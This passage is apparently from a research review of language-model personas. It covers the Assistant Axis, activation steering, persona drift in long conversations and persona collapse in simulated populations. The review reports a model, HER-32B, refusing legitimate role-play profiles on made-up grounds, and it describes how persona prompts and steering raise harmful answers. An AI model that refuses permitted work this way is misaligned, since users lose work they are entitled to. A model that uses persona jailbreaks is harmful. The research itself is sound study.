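A subtraction like this gives some direction for any two sets of answers, so its existence proves little. Better evidence comes from an analysis in which Lu and colleagues left out the default persona and looked for the directions along which the role vectors differ most. The strongest of these directions ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the roles fell along it in much the same way in all three models (correlations above 0.92). When the researchers then added the default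 persona, it lay only 3% of the range from the consultants' end. The direction closely resembles the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

On the next nine directions, the default persona was 27% to 50% of the way across the range, measured from the nearer edge (50% is the exact middle). It is therefore extreme in how little it resembles a dramatic character, but on many other directions a prompt has room to move the model either way.

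In Qwen, the traits most associated with the default end include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. The main directions in Gemma were nearly identical before and after post-training, so post-training did not create all of this. The default persona's location also varies with the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a similar direction in many languages and compared each with the English one. The average cosine similarity was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little.

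### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour using activation steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. They chose 50 roles close to the default persona, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Without steering, the models typically did the job while still identifying as an AI. For example, when Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it.

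With some steering away from the default, Qwen, Gemma and Llama all took on new identities more often. Qwen mostly invented human lives, saying in one case that it had been born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose whatever their role. The axis therefore seems to control how completely a model gives up its assistant identity, rather than extraversion or any other single trait.

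### A position that shifts

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the default persona's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature.

The user's latest message had the most influence on where the model's next answer fell on the axis. A statistical model given only the meaning of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the language model had moved since its previous answer. Models could also move back towards the default. In one conversation, Qwen began as an unethical character, but a series of ordinary requests for explanations returned it to the default range. It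 then refused a harmful request in half of the runs.

The researchers used activation capping to stabilize the default persona. Whenever a model's position on the axis falls below a set minimum, capping raises it to that minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this method cut harmful responses to hostile persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four ability tests.

None of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations. Some of them, including some reasoning models, drifted substantially from the assistant's usual manner in long coding sessions. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, coding kept the models near the default, but the conversations were short.

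Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. This counts against a strong version of the resting-state explanation, in which the default pulls the model back whatever the user does. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which the model starts at the default and stays near it until something in the text is strong enough to move it away.

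### How a resting state could spoil a graded request

Suppose that a prompt moves a model only halfway from its default to the requested level. Llama3-70b's default agreeableness is about 97 out of 100, so a request for 60 would produce 78.5 and a request for 80 would produce 88.5. The 20-point difference between the requests shrinks to 10 points in the scores. If scores also vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the request for 80 gives the higher score only 76% of the time, compared with 92% if the prompt had its full effect.

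A resting state can therefore explain compression and, if there is some noise, level confusion. It also predicts that errors will tend towards the default, as they did when Llama 3.1-8B was assigned other personality types but kept expressing its own, ENFJ. It can't explain why some requests for more of a trait produced less of it.

Weak requests seem to leave a model nearer its starting point. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used prompts to produce both ends of 402 trait scales and counted a scale as usable if there were at least ten strong answers at each end. An instruction that only named the trait made 63% of the scales usable. Adding a well-known character who has the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, raised this to 96%. One end was harmful on 54 of the scales. The instruction alone produced too few strong answers at that end on 18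 of them, but adding a character produced enough on all 54.

Traces of the default persona also remain inside a model that is playing someone else. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks activations down into separate features to study Gemma-3-4B, a small model. They compared its default persona with a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, using prompts that said little more than "You are X". Features that produce typical assistant behaviour, such as offering help, were active in an average of 82% of the default persona's samples and 57% of the other personas'. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona, including the dog. The assistant features were almost absent in characters from stories the model wrote.

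This comparison probably exaggerates how much of the assistant remains, because most of the users' messages were emotional. A kind teacher or a loyal dog might well comfort an upset user, while a character in a story has no user to comfort.

Danilov and colleagues also found a feature that works like a switch between the detached assistant and an immersed character. It was active in 8% of the default persona's samples and at least 91% of each assigned persona's, with similar strength whenever it was active. If immersion is mostly on or off, asking for a milder persona may not produce a halfway state. But a second, similar feature varied much more in strength, and the researchers say immersion as a whole may be graded. Even if it isn't, a model could be fully immersed in a character who is only slightly extraverted.

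### Short prompts with deep effects

PersonaScope, a set of tests that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, gives reason to doubt that weak requests fail simply because they are short, and that longer prompts or further training would fix them. Its main measure, adoption depth, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether a model identifies as the persona and keeps doing so when asked to step out of character. A second measure, value drift, reflects how far the persona changes the model's answers on moral and safety questions.

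The researchers turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| Short system prompt, with an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt with the name alone | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
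| Fine-tuning tied to a trigger in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Berczi and colleagues conclude that on permissive models (those that readily take on a persona), a two-sentence prompt can match the depth of fine-tuning. Their direct evidence is limited because they fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, and only as Voldemort and Stalin. Llama-3.3-70B reached a depth of 0.96 with a system prompt, but they had no fine-tuned version to compare it with.

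Llama-3.3-70B is also one of the models in which Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis, so a prompt moved it far from its default persona even though that default was clear. It may have kept its AI identity in their steering experiment because of the role it was given. A model can act as a debugger and still present itself as an AI, but playing Voldemort means dropping the assistant persona. A request for slightly more extraversion is more like the debugger role, because the model can follow it and remain an assistant.

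The prompt that gave only a name changed how the model identified itself much more than it changed the model's values. This fits the idea that a weaker request moves the model only part of the way toward the requested persona, and it suggests that how far the model moves depends on which aspect of the persona a test measures.

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved very differently, reaching a depth of only 0.35 with a system prompt. It rarely refused questions about its identity, but it kept answering as its default persona. Berczi and colleagues suspect this is due to Anthropic's character and safety training. If they are right, how strongly a model keeps to its default persona depends on the developer. A follow-up, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, found another such difference between two models prompted to be Claude. GLM switched to a distinct second character, while Kimi's style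 and behaviour didn't change.

### The objection from character training

A commenter on the PersonaScope post was "quite skeptical" of the result because an earlier paper had found a large gap between prompting and fine-tuning under adversarial prompts. The commenter asked whether the results differed because a 70-billion-parameter model follows system prompts much better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

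In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven personas, such as a sarcastic assistant and a poetic one. They then added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and trained a classifier to recognize the persona from the text. Personas set by a system prompt were especially brittle, often reverting to a generic helpful assistant. Fine-tuned personas were the most robust on average.

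PersonaScope also prompts the model to step out of character, so that kind of pressure alone can't explain why the results differ. Scale is a plausible explanation, but the studies differ in other ways. Voldemort is a famous character with a distinct identity, whereas a sarcastic assistant told to be natural can stop being sarcastic. PersonaScope's depth score relies heavily on the model's statements about its identity, while the classifier evaluated ordinary answers. Nobody has run both tests on the same models and personas.

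Fine-tuning also has limits. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested Maiya and colleagues' kind of fine-tuned persona on prompts unlike the chat messages used in training. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from roughly 0.86–0.95 in the original adversarial test to 0.29–0.55. Even when a model's answers suggest that it has fully adopted a persona, it may have changed little internally. In *When role playing do models believe what they say*, fine-tuning on a persona changed what models said but barely changed their internal representation of which statements were true.

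PersonaScope is evidence about whether a prompt can replace the default persona. It didn't test prompts for a character at partial intensity, such as a milder Voldemort, so its results are compatible with a model that has only two settings, the default persona and the full character.

### A preference direction that works for other personas

If a persona changed the default only slightly, the assistant's preferences should still affect the persona's choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks with no persona prompt. They used the choices to calculate how much the model favoured each task, then found a direction in its activations that predicted these preferences. Next, they assigned the model six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character, and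 steered each persona's choices by adding the same direction to the activations on one task's text and subtracting it from those on the other's. On average, the chance that a persona chose a given task rose from about 5% when they steered against it to about 95% when they steered towards it.

A direction trained on the assistant alone controls the choices of characters with very different preferences. The evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (r = −0.15) but positively with the direction's predictions (r = 0.24). In open-ended writing, steering along the direction could make the evil persona more evil. The direction seems to represent what the current character favours rather than what the assistant would choose.

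Gilg and colleagues also checked for a hidden pull towards the assistant and found that it was "not a special attractor". They trained a direction on each persona and used it to predict the other personas' preferences. Its errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Beyond that, they resembled the assistant's preferences no more than those of several other characters.

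This weakens one argument for the resting state. Danilov and colleagues' shared features could be common machinery that any character uses, in which case a persona could have them and still have left the default. But the result concerns preferences between tasks, not trait levels, and it may not generalize. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, and in that model the preference directions of the assistant and a persona fine-tuned to be sadistic predicted almost nothing about each other.

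### Testing graded requests inside the model

Lu and colleagues used role prompts that named a character but didn't specify how strongly to play it. They also computed directions for 240 traits, using prompts that either encouraged or discouraged each trait, with no levels in between. They varied only the steering strength by degrees.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) come closest to the missing experiment in *Neural Transparency*. They had Claude Haiku write system prompts for eight traits at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They then gave the prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and measured its position along each trait's direction at the end of the prompt. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in position for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

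So even a small model's activations can reflect the requested degree, at least when the prompt describes it in sentences. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because Karny and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the best-fitting layer. More importantly, they measured the activations before the model had written anything. The activations might only reflect strong words in the prompt, and the difference between levels could still disappear from the answer.

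A full test would collect the same scores as a test of percentages, at several levels and with no persona, along with measurements inside the model. For each answer, researchers would record the model's position on the Assistant Axis and on the trait's own direction, and a judge who hadn't seen the request would rate the trait in the text. If the default persona is the cause, weak requests should leave all three measurements close to their default values. Researchers could then repeat the requests while steering the model slightly away from the default. If this made the levels more distinct, that would be good evidence that the default persona had been keeping them close together. If neighbouring levels were still hard to tell apart, the lack of a shared scale would be the likelier cause.

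## What happens to an assigned persona over a long conversation

Most of the experiments so far measured a persona in a single answer or on a questionnaire, and the dialogues that Cho and Cheong scored for consistency had only ten remarks per speaker. A tutor or a simulated patient has to keep its persona for much longer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested eight personas in conversations of 102 rounds, each made up of one user message and one reply. As the conversations went on, the models kept to their personas less, and their answers became more like the ones they gave with no persona.

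### Saved conversations and test questions

The seven models were Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen 3 (4B and 30B), Llama-Nemotron (8B and 49B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model had a system prompt with instructions to be a fictional character, such as the conceited hunter Gaston or the clueless office manager Michael Scott, and never to reveal that it was an AI.

The researchers first generated two kinds of conversation. Persona-directed conversations were interviews, with questions like "What is your favorite book or author?" Goal-oriented conversations used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. Every model received the same user messages and wrote its own replies, as each character and with no persona. The researchers ran each conversation twice, with the messages in a different order.

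They then cut each conversation at ten points, after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. They added each test question to a separate copy of the shortened conversation, so one test answer couldn't influence the next, and the model answered the question as if it were the next message. For example, a model playing the vampire Lestat might get the question "How can I kill my neighbor?" at the start and again after 102 rounds.

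The questions covered personality, the character's life, general tasks and safety. A further test, IFBench, checked whether the model could follow precise constraints, such as using four different conjunctions. A program scored IFBench and an LLM judge scored the rest. The judge also rated the replies within the conversations on style, knowledge of the character and whether they stayed in character.

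### What faded and what improved

| Measure | Interviews | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Fell | Fell further |
| Match with the character's Big Five traits | Fell | Fell further |
| Answers about the character's life | Got worse | Got worse by a similar amount |
| General tasks | Improved to the default persona's level | Improved, then got worse |
| IFBench | No clear trend | Got worse |
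| Refusals of harmful requests | Rose | Rose |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Rose | Did not rise |

All seven models showed a significant difference between interviews and tasks. The results for individual models appear only in charts without printed values. The chart scale for fidelity lost within conversations goes up to 75 points out of 100, and the scale for the difference between interviews and tasks goes up to 30.

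The models still had room for the persona prompt, even in the longest conversation, which had about 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model that produced it can read 262,000 at once.

The models became safer in one respect as their personas faded. At the start, the personas answered harmful requests more often than the default persona did, but their refusal rate approached the default's as the conversation went on. They also refused more harmless requests over time, which is harder to describe as a return to the default. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemini was still in character as the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff when it declined to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying it wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant".

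### Return to the default or general decay

In this experiment, the persona's traits moved away from the character's profile and towards the profile of the same model with no persona, especially in the task conversations. Models do worse at many tasks when the input is long, and this general deterioration could make a persona fade. But deterioration alone wouldn't explain why the traits moved in this particular direction, or why some answers improved.

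Luz de Araujo and colleagues then compared the wording of the answers, using a tool that finds words and combinations of words typical of one set of texts but not another. When Gemini played Gaston, "Magnificent" was typical of the persona, while the combination "As", "an", "AI" was typical of the default. The researchers identified such patterns in answers with no preceding conversation, then counted them in answers given after increasingly long conversations. The persona's patterns became rarer and the default's more common. When the researchers repeated the search on answers given after the full conversations, they found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the persona from the default (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%).

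This is good evidence of a partial return to the default. The return was only partial because there were still more than half as many distinguishing patterns as at the start. Some general decay also occurred, since in the task conversations the quality of answers to general tasks eventually fell even when the model had no persona.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description, weakening its influence relative to the model's habits from training. In an earlier experiment, summarized in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. They suspected that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports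 similar fading when a persona enters the model as a fixed list of numbers instead of a written prompt.

### The cost of staying in character

The assigned personas generally followed instructions less well than the default persona, and the gap narrowed as the assigned personas faded. Luz de Araujo and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity to the persona and instruction following. Their example is a Socratic tutor that should ask questions but may start explaining the answer, which would defeat the tutor's purpose even if the explanation were correct.

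The size of this trade-off is uncertain. On general tasks, the LLM judge chose the better of two answers, but it agreed with a human rater in only 58% of 50 cases, where chance agreement would be about 50%. The researchers say that many of these pairs were equally good or equally bad. On IFBench, which doesn't depend on a judge, the personas scored only a few points below the default. The prompt also created some of the conflict by telling the model to answer within the limits of its character, since a character like Gaston would probably know little about binary numbers.

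Larger models kept their personas better. The researchers sorted the models into three size groups, with the smaller model of each family at the bottom and Gemini alone at the top. Each step up in size reduced the loss of fidelity within conversations by about 14 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 22) and the loss on questions about the character's life by about 18 points. It also narrowed the gap between persona and default on general tasks by about 9 points. Because Gemini was the only model in the top group, part of this effect could come from how Google trained it. Even the largest models lost a significant amount of fidelity.

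### Two directions of drift

Lu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since in some of their conversations the default persona drifted away from itself. The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Lu and colleagues | Luz de Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Default persona, no system prompt | Fictional character |
| Length | Up to 15 turns | 102 rounds |
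| Topics | Coding, writing, emotional problems, the nature of AI | Interviews, everyday tasks |
| Measure | Position on one direction inside the model | Ratings and wording of the text |
| Main movement | Away from the default in emotional and philosophical conversations | Towards the default, more so in everyday tasks |

The topics explain much of the difference. Practical requests seem to move a model towards the assistant persona, whatever persona it starts with. Emotional messages, philosophical messages and requests for a particular literary voice moved the models Lu and colleagues tested away from it.

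Qwen moved in both directions in the conversation it began as an unethical character, a broker of inside information. It moved away from its default persona when the user asked about the broker's background, and back toward it when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. The first question would fit in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' interviews, and the second among their everyday tasks.

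But topic can't be the only influence, because the personas also faded in interviews that were only about them. The latest user message, which had the most influence in Lu and colleagues' conversations, can't be the only influence either. In *Persistent Personas?*, that message was the same test question at every conversation length, so any change in the answers had to come from the conversation before it. A long history therefore seems to weaken an assigned persona even when the current message doesn't. Lu and colleagues' main conversations couldn't have shown this, because the models in them had no assigned persona.

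The default persona can also drift over a long conversation. In the long coding sessions of *ContextEcho*, some models drifted from the assistant's usual manner almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary didn't reliably restore that manner. Luz de Araujo and colleagues partly allowed for such changes by testing the default persona in the same long conversations as the characters.

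### Whether a requested level lasts

Luz de Araujo and colleagues always asked for the full character, so their results don't show what happens to a persona that starts at 60% or 80% of a trait. Their conversations were also longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats. *Stable Personas* partly fills this gap with a second experiment, in which seven models played the same three levels of ADHD symptoms in conversations of only 18 turns. Three LLM judges rated the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 36.

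Between turns 6 and 18, the average rating fell by 3.5 points for the high level and 2.4 for the moderate level, and rose by 0.2 for the low level. The changes varied widely by model. At the high level, GPT 5.1's rating fell by 5.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 1.6. At the moderate level, Gemini 3 Pro's rating rose by 0.3.

These changes are roughly what we would expect if each persona moved towards the default in proportion to its distance from it. In single texts from the same study, the average ratings were 20.0 for the high level, 15.6 for moderate, 0.35 for low and 2.2 for the default. If the conversations had similar ratings at turn 6, the high and moderate personas each moved a little under a fifth of the way to the default between turns 6 and 18.

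On the same assumption, the gap between high and moderate would shrink from 4.4 points to 3.3, while the ratings at each level became more scattered. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a conversation at the high level would be rated above one at the moderate level about 83% of the time at turn 6 but 72% at turn 18. Fading can therefore cause level confusion between requests that were easier to distinguish earlier.

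The true decline may be steeper, because the judges rated the whole conversation up to each point, including its early turns. But a model might also mention its persona's most obvious symptoms early and then have less reason to repeat them, as a person might. The models' self-reports changed by no more than 0.2 points on average, so the models could still describe the persona even as they expressed it less strongly. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a model representing an identity and speaking as that identity.

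In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tried to keep persona intensity steady in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns at the high and moderate levels, and judges rated only the latest four turns. Repeating the full persona prompt during the conversation reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder to follow it reduced drift by 22–27%. Neither result rules out dilution as the cause of drift, because each inserted message was present for only one reply and no conversation received more than five.

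More specific instructions reduced drift by 87%. Another model wrote them by comparing the persona's current rating on each of 18 symptoms with its rating after the first four turns, then describing in a few sentences which behaviours to show more or less. This method had an advantage in the test because it used the same list of symptoms as the judges. It also aimed for the persona's initial level, which may differ from the level requested in the prompt. If a request for 80% produced 60% in the first few turns, the corrections would keep the persona at 60%.

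## Many assigned personas that come out alike

Some failures of persona prompting appear only when the same model plays many characters. Researchers who simulate survey respondents give a model hundreds of profiles and expect the answers to vary roughly as people's answers do. Three 2026 studies found too little variety, or variety of the wrong kind, which all three call "collapse".

A model's outputs under different assigned personas can resemble one another without resembling its default persona. Vicuna, for example, came out as ENFJ for all 16 assigned Myers-Briggs types but as ENTJ with no persona.

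Two of the studies support the first claim but can't establish the second, because they don't compare the same model's answers with and without an assigned persona. The third study assigns no persona, so it describes the default persona itself, which gives much the same kind of advice whatever the problem.

### How 1,144 profiles spread out

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built profiles from 26 attributes, including age, country, income, hobbies, criminal record and the Big Five traits. They sampled 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but realistic people, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant. Each prompt listed one person's attributes and told the model to answer entirely from that person's perspective.

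Every persona answered a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself three times. The researchers treated each persona's 44 questionnaire answers as a point in 44-dimensional space and compared the personas with 2,058 real respondents in that space on three measures.

Coverage is the share of real respondents with at least one persona nearby, where "nearby" means no further away than the respondent's fifth-nearest human neighbour. Uniformity, measured by the Hopkins statistic, is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points, near 1 for tight clumps and near 0 for a regular grid. Complexity estimates how many independent directions the personas vary in. If r₁ is the distance from a persona to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to the next, and so on up to the kth, then:

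Complexity = −1 / [(1/k) × Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ)]

This works because doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line but quadruples it on a flat surface. With more dimensions, more of the k neighbours lie near the outer edge, so the ratios approach 1 and the result rises. The complexity measure is needed because 2,000 personas spaced evenly along one long line could score well on the other two while differing in only one respect.

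The April version of the paper tested ten models, and an October revision kept eight. The table gives the April figures for those eight, in order of coverage. Rho is the correlation between the trait levels in the profiles and the questionnaire scores. Cohen's d is the difference between the high and low groups' average scores on a trait, divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

| | Coverage | Complexity | Hopkins | Rho | Cohen's d |
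|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.49 | 6.9 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
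| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model came close to people on both coverage and complexity. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, had the best coverage but only half the human complexity. HER-32B, MiniMax-M2-Her and the two CoSER models had extra training for role-play, which seems to have made coverage worse. Coverage fell from 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 in CoSER-Llama-8B, and from 0.64 in Qwen3-32B to 0.56 in CoSER-Qwen-32B and then 0.49 in HER-32B.

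Much of MiniMax-M2-Her's variety is noise, although the model looks more varied than people. In its self-introductions, only about 17% of the variation in features such as word choice and length came from differences between personas. The rest came from differences among the three attempts by each persona.

The ranking also changes with the task. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the midpoint for 84% of its questionnaire answers, yet it used the answer scale more evenly than any other model on the moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, and on 17 of the 131 dilemmas all its personas gave the same answer. The dilemmas are a weaker test because there were no human answers to compare with. The prompt also included an instruction to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", and a persona that followed it might well set its own politics and background aside.

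### Extraverts who are copies of one another

The models that followed the assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them. Every model with a rho above 0.9 had a Cohen's d above 6, whereas personality researchers consider a d of 2 very large. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models with high fidelity may just be better at caricaturing the traits.

A d of 2 is too strict a standard here, because the researchers formed the groups by assigning high or low levels of the trait. If trait scores follow a bell curve, the most and least extraverted thirds of a human population differ by a d of about 4.1, and the top and bottom tenths by about 8.5. Qwen3-32B's d of 13.7 is well above both. If its two groups were 3 points apart on the five-point scale, the standard deviation within each would be about 0.22 points. Nearly all the extraverts would then be about equally extraverted, as if the model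 had only two settings for the trait.

These results are good evidence that the personas come out alike, but not that they return to the default. Personas at opposite ends of a trait can't both match a single default. CoSER-Llama-8B's midpoint answers don't resemble the usual default either, which is warm, organized and calm rather than neutral on everything. The April version nevertheless says that collapse "follows directly" from post-training, which draws varied personas towards a helpful assistant. The October revision calls this plausible but unproven, and acknowledges that the study included no base models, which have had no post-training. Chen and Pan's claim that Qwen3-14B defaulted to a generic persona has a similar gap.

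The paper's claim about stereotypes also needs care, because in the April figures politics, gender, country and social class together explained at most about 2% of the variation in any model's moral judgments. The self-introductions give clearer evidence that models drop parts of a profile. On average, the eight models stated the persona's gender in 89% of introductions and its country in 86%, but its age in only 30% and its social class in 23%. But people also often leave out their social class, and a keyword search misses it when a text only implies it.

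### Personas a model refused to play

HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as someone with an intellectual disability, citing policies against "dehumanizing or stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups". It also refused a profile as contradictory, on the grounds that an accountant would have an education and that someone neurotic and disagreeable might not suit "a stable accounting career".

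An accountant with no education is unlikely, but the second objection is a stereotype about which personalities fit which jobs. It also excludes the kind of unusual person that a simulated population needs.

A refusal like this is the study's clearest example of a return to the default persona, because the model stops playing the character and talks about it from the outside. The paper doesn't report how often the model refused, so we can't attribute the low coverage to refusals.

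### More attributes, smaller differences

If a model ignores part of a long profile, adding detail may not make the persona more distinctive. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They started with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time.

Each persona answered the same questions on subjects such as advertising, website design and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's final-layer activations over these answers, which gave one point per persona, and then calculated the average distance between every pair of points. Their collapse figure is the percentage by which this distance shrinks:

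Collapse = 100 × (distance with two attributes − distance with five) / distance with two attributes

For the version of Qwen-72B trained to follow instructions, the distance fell 59%, from 14.38 to 5.90. Adding education accounted for about four-fifths of this drop. The later attributes had much smaller effects, and in Qwen3-8B adding the last one slightly increased the distance.

Some shrinkage could happen without any pull towards a particular character. Suppose a persona's activations were the average of its attributes' effects, and those effects were independent and equally strong. Each attribute would then count for less as the list grew, and going from two attributes to five would reduce the typical distance by about 37%. The base models' collapse, between 23% and 35%, is no larger than this, but the instruction-tuned models' collapse is larger, at between 54% and 59%.

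Two checks make prompt wording an unlikely cause. With three paraphrases of the same personas, the average distance in Qwen-72B was 16.34, 16.33 and 16.81. The researchers also kept the attributes the same and varied the length of the description:

| Length in tokens | Qwen-72B distance | Qwen-8B distance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (a table) | 9.94 | 5.87 |
| 15 | 14.57 | 7.09 |
| 150 | 14.80 | 7.85 |
| 1,080 | 13.10 | 5.63 |
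| 1,570 | 14.17 | 8.92 |
| 2,050 | 15.39 | 8.24 |

The distance between personas doesn't fall steadily with length, so the number and choice of attributes seem to matter more than the number of words. In Qwen-72B, for example, personas built from combinations that the researchers had identified as stable were 15.78 apart, compared with 5.88 for unstable combinations, which often included income or political identity.

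### From activations to behaviour

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that richer personas also reduce behavioural diversity, though their evidence is less direct. They picked pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly in real surveys, had models answer as members of each group, and checked whether the pairs that disagreed most in the surveys also disagreed most in the simulation. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to −0.37 across political opinions, moral dilemmas and ratings of websites.

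So the models put the differences between the wrong groups. But a correlation doesn't show how large those differences were, and they could have been wide. Selecting only pairs with strong disagreement narrows the range of human disagreement, which tends to weaken a correlation. The test also didn't compare simple personas with rich ones.

Another experiment compared simple and detailed personas, but it measured accuracy rather than diversity. Groups of personas defined by age and gender were 70.0% accurate at predicting whether marketing emails would get many clicks, while detailed customer profiles were 58.6% accurate. At predicting the popularity of companies' tweets, the simple personas scored about 62% and the detailed ones between 47% and 54%. However, the detailed personas represented each brand's typical customers, so the two groups differed in whom they represented as well as in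 how much detail the prompt included.

In an earlier experiment on written text, *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that adding detail to a persona made little difference. The experiment gave models creative-writing tasks with no persona, a short persona such as "a PR manager", or a longer description of the same person. In DeepSeek-V3, both kinds of persona made the wording somewhat more varied, but the longer descriptions increased variety barely more than the short ones. A measure of similarity in meaning was 0.58 in all three conditions. The personas therefore changed the words more than the content, which is closer to evidence of a persistent default than anything in the two larger studies. But the responses were to 100 different tasks, so the measure can't show how similarly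 two personas would answer the same one.

### One kind of advice for 1,280 problems

The default persona can be uniform too. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 1,280 personal problems from Reddit without telling the models to play anyone. They use "persona" to mean the approach a model takes in a single reply.

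An LLM judge scored how comforting or challenging each reply was, and how well it supported the reader's own choices and grasp of reality. Each reply fell into one of five roles based on these scores. The Healer comforts and the Stoic challenges, both constructively. The Enabler comforts and the Doomer challenges in unconstructive ways, and the Technician gives neutral, practical help.

The judge classed 99.8% of GPT-5.1's replies as Healer, 95.5% of Claude's and 91.3% of Gemini's, compared with 46.2% of the top-rated human comments on the same posts.

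Kumar and colleagues summarize this as an effective number of personas, which is the number of equally common roles that would be as diverse as the actual mix. It is 1 if every reply takes the same role and 5 if all five roles are equally common. If p is a role's share of the replies, the calculation adds up −p × ln p over the roles and raises e, about 2.718, to the power of the total:

| Role | Human share | −p ln p | Gemini share | −p ln p |
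|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | 46.2% | 0.357 | 91.3% | 0.083 |
| Stoic | 7.6% | 0.196 | 4.1% | 0.131 |
| Technician | 5.1% | 0.152 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Enabler | 20.2% | 0.323 | 4.2% | 0.133 |
| Doomer | 20.9% | 0.327 | 0.4% | 0.022 |
| Total | | 1.355 | | 0.369 |
| Effective number | | 3.87 | | 1.45 |

Claude's effective number was 1.24 and GPT-5.1's was 1.01, so GPT-5.1 in effect had a single role.

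The size of the gap between models and people depends heavily on the judge. When Gemma-4-31B did the scoring, the models' Healer shares fell to between 55% and 79% and their effective numbers rose to between 2.10 and 3.10, while the human figures changed to 14% and 4.65. Under all three judges, the models were less varied than people and took the Healer role more often. That role includes neutral-toned replies that help readers think about their own situation, as well as reassuring ones.

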